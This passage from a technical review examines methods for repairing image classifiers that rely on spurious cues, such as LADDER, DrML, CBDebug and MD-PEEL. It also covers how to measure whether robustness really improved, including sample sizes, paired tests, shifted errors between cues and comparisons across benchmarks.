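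*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists Just Train Twice among the methods that need group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to select the final version of every model it compares, including those designed to train without them. A developer who trains without a description of the inputs that cause failures may therefore still need one to choose the settings.

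### Using groups inferred from language

LADDER obtains its group labels from sentences, so nobody has to label the attribute in the images. For each hypothesis, it balances a held-out set by the inferred attribute and retrains a separate copy of the last layer. For a new image, LADDER uses the last layer whose hypothesis best matches the image.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on two sets of everyday images, the chest X-rays in CXR14, and two sets of mammograms. For the chest X-rays, "worst group" always means collapsed lungs without a chest tube, and for the mammograms it always means cancers and other abnormalities without calcifications (small calcium deposits).

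| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Chest X-rays | RSNA mammograms | VinDr mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.5% | 87.2% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

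LADDER has the best score on every dataset, but its lead on Waterbirds may be due to weak baselines. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 92.9% for last-layer retraining, and Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for group DRO. It is safer to conclude that groups inferred from language work about as well as groups labelled by hand. The captions also affect LADDER's score, which reached 93.1% on Waterbirds with captions from GPT-4o instead of BLIP, a smaller model.

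The medical gains are larger but harder to interpret. All the patients in these fixed groups have the condition, so a model can score higher by calling more images positive. Someone deciding whether to use the repaired model would also need to know its false alarm rate.

The rule for choosing a last layer is also questionable. An X-ray without a tube matches the hypothesis about tubes poorly, so the program will often use a last layer that was balanced for another attribute. The improvement on patients without tubes may come partly from related hypotheses, such as fluid in the chest. Testing each last layer on the same X-rays would show which ones help.

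### Correcting an image classifier with sentences

If images and sentences share an embedding space, sentences can even serve as the training data. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, call their method DrML. It applies to classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input:

1. Train the classifier on image embeddings.
2. Combine the attributes of an error slice into many sentences, such as "a photo of a gull in the forest", and label them with the correct class.
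3. Continue training the classifier on the embeddings of these sentences.

It is not obvious that this should work, because CLIP places images and sentences in separate regions of the space, even when they match. Let x be the embedding of an image, y that of its caption, and g = x − y the gap between them. A linear classifier with weights w gives the image the score

w · x = w · y + w · g

If w is at right angles to g, the last term is zero and the image and caption get the same score. Zhang and colleagues prove that training a linear model on images, with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights, leads to such weights if three conditions hold. The gap must be the same for every pair, it must be at right angles to all the image embeddings, and the image embeddings must average to zero once the component along the gap is removed.

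Real embeddings meet these conditions approximately. On COCO photos, the average gap for each kind of object pointed in nearly the same direction as the overall average gap, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. For individual pairs, the similarity was only 0.70. A linear classifier trained to recognise 80 kinds of object in these photos scored 67.9% on photos and 54.3% on captions, measured by macro F1, which combines precision and recall. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each caption embedding removed the average gap and raised the score on captions to 61.7%.

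The table shows the accuracy on Waterbirds before and after the correction, with two methods that train on images for comparison:

| Group | Before | DrML | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 32.3% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| Land birds on water | 65.2% | 82.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| Water birds on water | 95.5% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| Land birds on land | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

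Zhang and colleagues conclude that DrML outperforms Just Train Twice, which is true for three groups but not for the worst one. An accuracy of 55.6% is also only slightly better than guessing between two answers. Still, an improvement of 23 points without any new images is substantial, and accuracy on the other groups hardly fell. In a second test, the classifier had to predict gender from photos of faces, and Black people were underrepresented in the training data. DrML raised accuracy on their photos only from 90.0% to 90.8%.

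The method is most attractive when no images of the failure exist, since a developer can describe the failure in sentences instead. It is less promising for content that is hard to put into words, such as a texture. It would probably also work less well for the missing chest drain, because CLIP handles negation poorly.

### Removing a concept or an internal feature

Another option is to delete the cue from the model. This is easiest in a concept bottleneck model, where the cue may be one of the named concepts. Konforti and colleagues mention that earlier work did this either by setting the concept's weights in the label predictor to zero or by removing the concept and retraining.

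*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) compared removing concepts with and without retraining. Six people reviewed the concepts that two kinds of model used to tell water birds from land birds, and marked those that seemed spurious. One kind used about 10 to 30 concepts expressed in words, such as "harbor" and "hooked seabird beak", which CLIP scored for each picture. The other used 100 to 200 concepts represented by patches of training images.

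| Model after each step | Concepts in words, average | Concepts in words, worst group | Image patches, average | Image patches, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5% | 25.8% | 92.3% | 71.9% |
| Concepts removed | 61.2% | 13.9% | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 66.9% | 33.2% | 92.4% | 72.5% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% | 93.7% | 79.4% |

Simply removing the background concepts nearly halved the worst-group accuracy of the model whose concepts were words. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this model had relied on the background at the expense of other useful concepts, so little remained after the removal. The model whose concepts were image patches had more concepts left to use. Ordinary retraining did not solve the problem, because the data still contained the correlation. The retrained model replaced "harbor" and "lake" with "water", and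 "forest" with "bamboo".

Their own method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. The original model scores every picture for these concepts, and the scores serve as labels. The program then shuffles the class labels to create a version of the data without the correlation, and trains a small classifier to tell real combinations of scores and class from shuffled ones. If this classifier gives a combination a probability p of being shuffled, the picture's weight is

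u = p / (1 − p)

With perfect background labels, each Waterbirds picture of a water bird on land would get a weight of about 15, because such pictures make up 1.2% of the real data but would make up 17.2% after shuffling. Pictures of land birds on land would get about 0.8. CBDebug also mixes images of the removed concepts into pictures with low weights, for example by blending bamboo into a picture of a water bird on water. The picture keeps its label, so the model learns that bamboo does not determine the answer.

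The results for the model whose concepts are expressed in words varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for both removal and CBDebug. Reweighting without the blended images gave that model an even higher worst-group accuracy, 55.6%, so blending may not always be worthwhile.

Removing a concept is riskier when the concept is also useful. When a language model chose which concepts to remove from a classifier of blond hair in CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 19.9%. Removing "medium size", the concept behind some of the errors on Waterbirds, would carry the same risk, because size is a property of the bird and therefore real evidence. Predicting size more accurately would be a more suitable repair. Removing a concept would also not fix errors caused by a rare combination of correctly predicted concepts.

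The internal features of an ordinary network have no names, but setting a feature's weight in the last layer to zero removes it from the decision in the same way. Last-layer retraining does this automatically. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, it set 65% of the weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin images. Some of the removed features responded mainly to the coloured patches or the edges of the image, and some of the remaining ones responded only to the lesion. Other features responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. Keeping such a feature preserves some of the patch's influence, but removing it discards information about the lesion.

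## Measuring whether robustness improved

A repair can raise one measure of robustness and lower another, so a claim that a model became more robust should name the measure. For a model f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the usual measures are

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over |δ| ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / inputs in g)

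slice accuracy = correct answers in S / inputs in S

In the first formula, 1[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation δ. In the last formula, S is the set of test inputs that fit the failure description.

Robust accuracy does not measure how a model handles content missing from the test set. If no test image shows a stop sign in snow, perturbing the test images will not reveal how the model handles stop signs in snow.

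Worst-group accuracy measures how a model performs on particular content, but only for groups that somebody has defined, and it gives the result for only the worst of them. If the worst group rises from 60% to 70% while another falls from 90% to 71%, worst-group accuracy still improves by 10 points. It also tends to underestimate the model's true accuracy on its worst group when the groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of eight groups and the test set has 50 images of each, the lowest of the eight results will typically be about 72%.

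Slice accuracy measures the described failure directly but doesn't measure performance on other inputs. A model that labelled every X-ray "collapsed lung" would score 100% on the slice of collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

### How many images a claim needs

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test images fit a description, and a repair raises the model's accuracy on them from 60% (30 images) to 72% (36 images). If nothing else changes, average accuracy rises by only 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the average could easily overlook the improvement.

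The 12-point gain on the slice looks large, but it is uncertain. If the developer tested the two models on separate samples of 50 images, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 50) = 0.094

or about 9 points. The gain is only 1.3 times as large. Researchers usually look for a gain of about two standard errors, which would take about 123 images per sample. Even then, a repair with a true effect of 12 points would fall short about half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to be below 12 points as above. About 240 images per sample would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

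Testing both models on the same images usually needs fewer of them. Images that are hard for the old model tend to be hard for the new one too, and images that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Only the images on which the models differ matter. If the repair fixes b images and breaks c of the n images in the slice, then

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

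The table shows three ways to get from 30 correct answers to 36. The last column uses McNemar's test, which calculates how often the split between fixed and broken images would be at least this uneven if a coin toss decided each one.

| Images fixed | Images broken | Standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4.6 points | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 6.1 points | 11% |
| 13 | 7 | 8.8 points | 26% |

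The same gain is fairly convincing evidence in the first row but weak evidence in the last. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

These calculations compare two particular networks, but training the same network again from a different random starting point gives a different result. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, ran one repair three times, from the search for cues to the retraining, and the worst-group accuracies ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. That range is as large as the gain in the example. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, training five old and five new networks reduces the part of the standard error due to this variation to about 2.5 points.

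### Comparing the repair with simpler ones

Accuracy can improve for reasons that have little to do with the description. Suppose a developer adds 500 images that fit the description, and slice accuracy rises from 60% to 72%. Adding 500 random images instead might raise it to 64%, and adding the 500 images on which the model has the highest loss might raise it to 69%. Using the description would then yield 3 points more than selecting by loss, which requires no description. If the added images come from an image generator, the fair comparison is an equal number of generic generated images, such as those from the caption "a photo of a cat". All the models should also train for the same length of time.

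Jain and colleagues came close to this standard. They used random, low-confidence and generic generated images as controls, and repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment five times.

The test images should belong to the slice but not have been used to discover it. A model tends to score higher on new images from a slice than on the images the search used to find it, even if nobody changes the model. A developer who takes the "before" figure from the search and the "after" figure from new images will mistake this rise for an improvement, so both figures should come from the new images.

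The tool under test should not decide which images belong to the slice, as it did for the white cats on grass in CIFAR-10.

The tool's hypotheses also need a control. Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, compares a model's mistakes with its confident successes to guess which cues the model relies on. It then edits the suspected cue and measures how much the model's output changes. At first, Alavi compared this change with the effect of minor edits, such as flipping or cropping the image. With that comparison, the method also wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, which were edits of the same kind that left the cue unchanged, such as replacing one water background with another. This happened because almost any large edit changed the model's output on the images the method had selected. When Alavi used such placebos as the comparison instead, the false confirmations disappeared and the genuine ones remained,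 but Alavi made this correction after seeing the problem.

Edited images can also put a limit on how much a particular cue can hurt. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, Alavi's formula is

error with the cue changed ≤ ordinary error + (share of edits that change the answer) / (1 − share of bad edits)

A bad edit alters the object itself but still passes an automatic check. Auditing a random sample of the accepted edits gives an upper limit on the share that are bad. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of ordinary images, changes its answer after 3% of background swaps, and at most 6% of the swaps are bad. Its error with swapped backgrounds is then at most 2 + 3/0.94, or 5.2%.

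The limit is conservative. In a test on bird photos, it was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit assumes that the edits that pass the check are typical of all images, and it applies only to the kinds of edit tried, one at a time. It also requires images and checks that the search for cues did not use.

### When fixing one cue makes another worse

Many benchmarks, including Waterbirds, contain only one known spurious cue, so they cannot show whether a repaired model has switched to another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car in front of a city or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training data, the background matches the type of car 95%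 of the time, and so does the object. Both are mismatched in only 0.25% of the pictures.

The team trained networks with group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. They gave it labels for the background, for the object, or for both. Li and colleagues report how far accuracy drops when a cue is misleading. The table converts these drops into accuracies:

| Training | Usual mix of pictures | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
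|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Repairing the model with background labels reduced the accuracy drop for misleading backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but increased the drop for misleading objects from 11.3 to 26.9. Object labels had the opposite effect. Both repairs would have looked successful if only the worst group had been reported, because accuracy rose by at least 10 points on pictures where both cues were misleading.

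The last row shows a problem with reporting only the drops. With both sets of labels, accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds fell from 83.2% to 80.7%, but the drop for those pictures shrank from 14.6 to 10.9 points because accuracy on the usual mix fell even further.

Methods that infer the groups from a model's mistakes had the same difficulty. When Just Train Twice collected the mistakes after one pass through the data, it reduced the drop for backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points but increased the drop for objects from 11.2 to 13.3. When it collected them after two passes, the drops were 23.3 points for backgrounds and 5.3 for objects. This seems to be because the network learns the cues at different times. After one pass, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After the second, both figures were about 71%.

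Li and colleagues found similar trade-offs in networks trained on natural photos. One network, pretrained on 3.6 billion images from Instagram, lost 19.8 points on artistic renditions of objects, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary network of the same design. But it lost 10.4 points when the background changed, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary network.

Other examples are less convincing. Many ImageNet photos of cartons carry a watermark, and networks have learned to treat a watermark as a sign of a carton. Adding a watermark raised one network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points, and by 36 points after the team reduced the network's reliance on texture. ImageNet has 50 validation photos per class, so the six-point difference is three photos, which is much weaker evidence than the results from UrbanCars.

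### Why a repair can shift errors

Alavi explains the effect with a model in which the real feature and each cue add or subtract a fixed number of points. The answer is correct if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself contributes 2 points towards the right answer, the background 3 and the object 2.5. A misleading cue subtracts its points instead of adding them. The repair removes the influence of the background:

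| Picture | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues helpful | 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Misleading background | 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Misleading object | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both misleading | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

Before the repair, a helpful background outweighed a misleading object in some pictures. The model gets those pictures wrong once the repair removes the background cue. The lowest total still rises, from −3.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this kind of model, removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the harm a repair does.

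A partial repair is enough if the real feature outweighs the remaining cues combined, because the model then classifies every group correctly. In the example, if the object contributed only 1.5 points, removing the background would leave a total of at least 0.5 for every picture.

Deep networks are more complicated, but Alavi's experiments with them mostly matched the prediction. In one, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four planted cues, such as a coloured border. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. When a repair removed a helpful cue but left a misleading one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

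The harm was much smaller in a pretrained network that classified real birds pasted onto real backgrounds, some with a watermark. Removing its reliance on the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. The same repair raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when it also covered the watermark. Most developers would probably accept that trade, but they need to know about both changes to decide.

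A developer should therefore measure accuracy for every combination of the known cues. Two cues that can each be helpful or misleading give four combinations per class, and four cues give 16, so the test set must grow with the number of cues. These measurements don't cover unknown cues. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that passing tests for known cues does not show that a model has learned the features that matter for the task.

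### Comparing methods across benchmarks

The same survey notes that researchers often develop similar repair methods under different names and seldom compare them. Alavi ran a broader comparison on five standard benchmarks, using the same optimiser for every method. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the methods, averaged over three runs. Spawrious is a set of dog pictures in which breed is correlated with location. It has a simpler version, where each breed has one usual location, and a harder version, where each has several.

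| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, simpler | Spawrious, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
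| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | – | – | – |

No method is best on every benchmark. Just Train Twice helps a great deal on UrbanCars but lowers accuracy on the harder version of Spawrious, so a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on another. Most methods score much higher than ordinary training on UrbanCars, but that score does not show whether they reduced errors from one cue by increasing errors from another.

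Exact edits change a cue with the same operations that created the benchmark, such as swapping the background behind a cut-out bird. A developer with ordinary photos can't use those operations. When an image generator made the edits, MD-PEEL scored 13.5 points lower on Waterbirds and 22.1 points lower on UrbanCars than with exact edits, because many of the accepted edits had not changed the background. The last row therefore shows what the method could achieve with a better editor.

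Results also depend on how researchers run the baselines. Just Train Twice scored 49.8% on CelebA in Alavi's tests but 81.1% in the figures that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled. Tuning is a likely reason, because the method is sensitive to its settings and Alavi used each network's final version instead of choosing the best one on validation data. The 31-point difference is larger than most published gains, so a new method's lead over an old one may depend mainly on how carefully its developers tuned the old one.

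### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

Robust accuracy is easier to measure than accuracy on described content, because a program can perturb any test set automatically. It would be a convenient substitute if the two rose together. In 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested this with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. A more accurate model usually does better on a new test set as well, so the study separates robustness from general accuracy:

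effective robustness = accuracy on the new test set − accuracy expected from the model's standard accuracy

relative robustness = accuracy of the treated model on the new test set − accuracy of the untreated model

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to 78 ordinary models. Suppose an untreated model scores 85% on the standard test and 74% on the new one, as expected. After treatment, it scores 80% and 72%. Ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test reach 68% on the new one, so the treated model's effective robustness is 4 points. Its relative robustness is −2 points, because its accuracy on the new test fell from 74% to 72%. Treatment made the drop between the tests smaller, but a user would still be better off with the untreated model, which scores higher on both.

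This happened with adversarially trained models on video. The researchers took a frame from each video and looked for the nearby frame on which the model did worst. On one of the two video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet50 models averaged −8.5 points.

Adversarial robustness did not predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.24 for robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur. Training on larger and more varied data helped most consistently, but the gains were small, and one network trained on about 300 times as much data did not improve.

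One adversarially trained model was an exception on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. It had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so adversarial training can help with some natural changes. The study did not include group DRO, because the researchers knew of no ImageNet models trained with it.

Adversarial training can also increase reliance on spurious cues, and the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues shows why the type of limit matters. It predicts a number Y from features X with weights θ. Under the worst allowed perturbation, its squared error is

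(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖)²

where ⟨X, θ⟩ is the prediction. The size of the weights, ‖θ‖, determines how much damage the attacker can do. For an ℓ2 limit, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a real and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. The model makes the same predictions on clean data whether it puts a weight of 1 on the real feature or 0.5 on each. Under an ℓ2 limit, splitting the weight reduces ‖θ‖ from 1 to 0.71, so adversarial training favours using the spurious feature. Under an ℓ∞ limit, ‖θ‖ stays at 1, so splitting the weight has no advantage. But if the spurious feature has twice the scale, a weight of 0.25 on it has the same effect as 0.5 before, and ‖θ‖ falls to 0.75 even under the ℓ∞ limit.

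In their tests of image networks, reliance on backgrounds also increased more with ℓ2 training than with ℓ∞ training. They also found that a spurious correlation can raise robust accuracy if it holds in the test data too, and that stronger correlations raised accuracy further. Robust accuracy can therefore rise because a model relies more on a cue that a failure description identifies as a problem.

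Wang and colleagues found in a theoretical analysis from January 2026 that the effect of adversarial training also depends on how easily each feature separates the classes. They measure this by the squared distance from the midpoint between the classes to the centre of either one, in units of the spread within a class. At a distance of 1, a feature's value can be identified correctly from that feature alone 84% of the time, and at a distance of 2, 98% of the time. If the spurious feature is easier to separate and the correlation is severe, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can lower accuracy on balanced test data. If the real feature is easier to separate, small ℓ∞ perturbations can raise accuracy even when the correlation is severe. Separability is hard to measure in real photos, so developers cannot yet use this rule to predict how adversarial training will affect a given classifier.

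Some newer evaluations measure both kinds of robustness. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses OODRobustBench, which tests adversarially trained models on shifted datasets with and without attacks, and against six types of attack they did not train on. These scores would show whether a model resists only the attack it trained on. But they are averages over whole datasets, so a model's scores could improve while it still fails on a specific kind of input, such as white cats on grass.

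Feature-level attacks involve both kinds of robustness, because an attacker optimises them but they consist of visible content. Casper and colleagues achieved an average gain of 42 points by training on such attacks: 60 for patches, 32 for changes to one region of the generator's internal variables, and 33 for changes that affected the whole picture. Each training set had 1,024 images, and the researchers spread the attacks over both classes so that the network could not use an attack's presence as a clue.

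The network was trained and tested on the same type of attack each time, and the experiment's description mentions no separate test images, so some of the gain may be memorisation. The experiment also does not show whether training on pixel perturbations protects a network against visible features, or whether training on feature-level attacks helps with natural photos.

### Judging a published gain

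- Look for the number of images in the slice, and for how many of them the repair fixed and how many it broke.
- Check that both models faced the same fresh images, and that someone other than the tool decided which images fit the description.
- Compare the gain with what an equal amount of random, high-loss or generic synthetic data achieved.
- Compare it with the variation between training runs, and check that the developers tuned the older methods as carefully as their own.
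- Look up the accuracy for the other classes and for every combination of known cues, because drops and worst-group scores can hide losses.
- If the evidence is robust accuracy, ask for a separate test on the described content.
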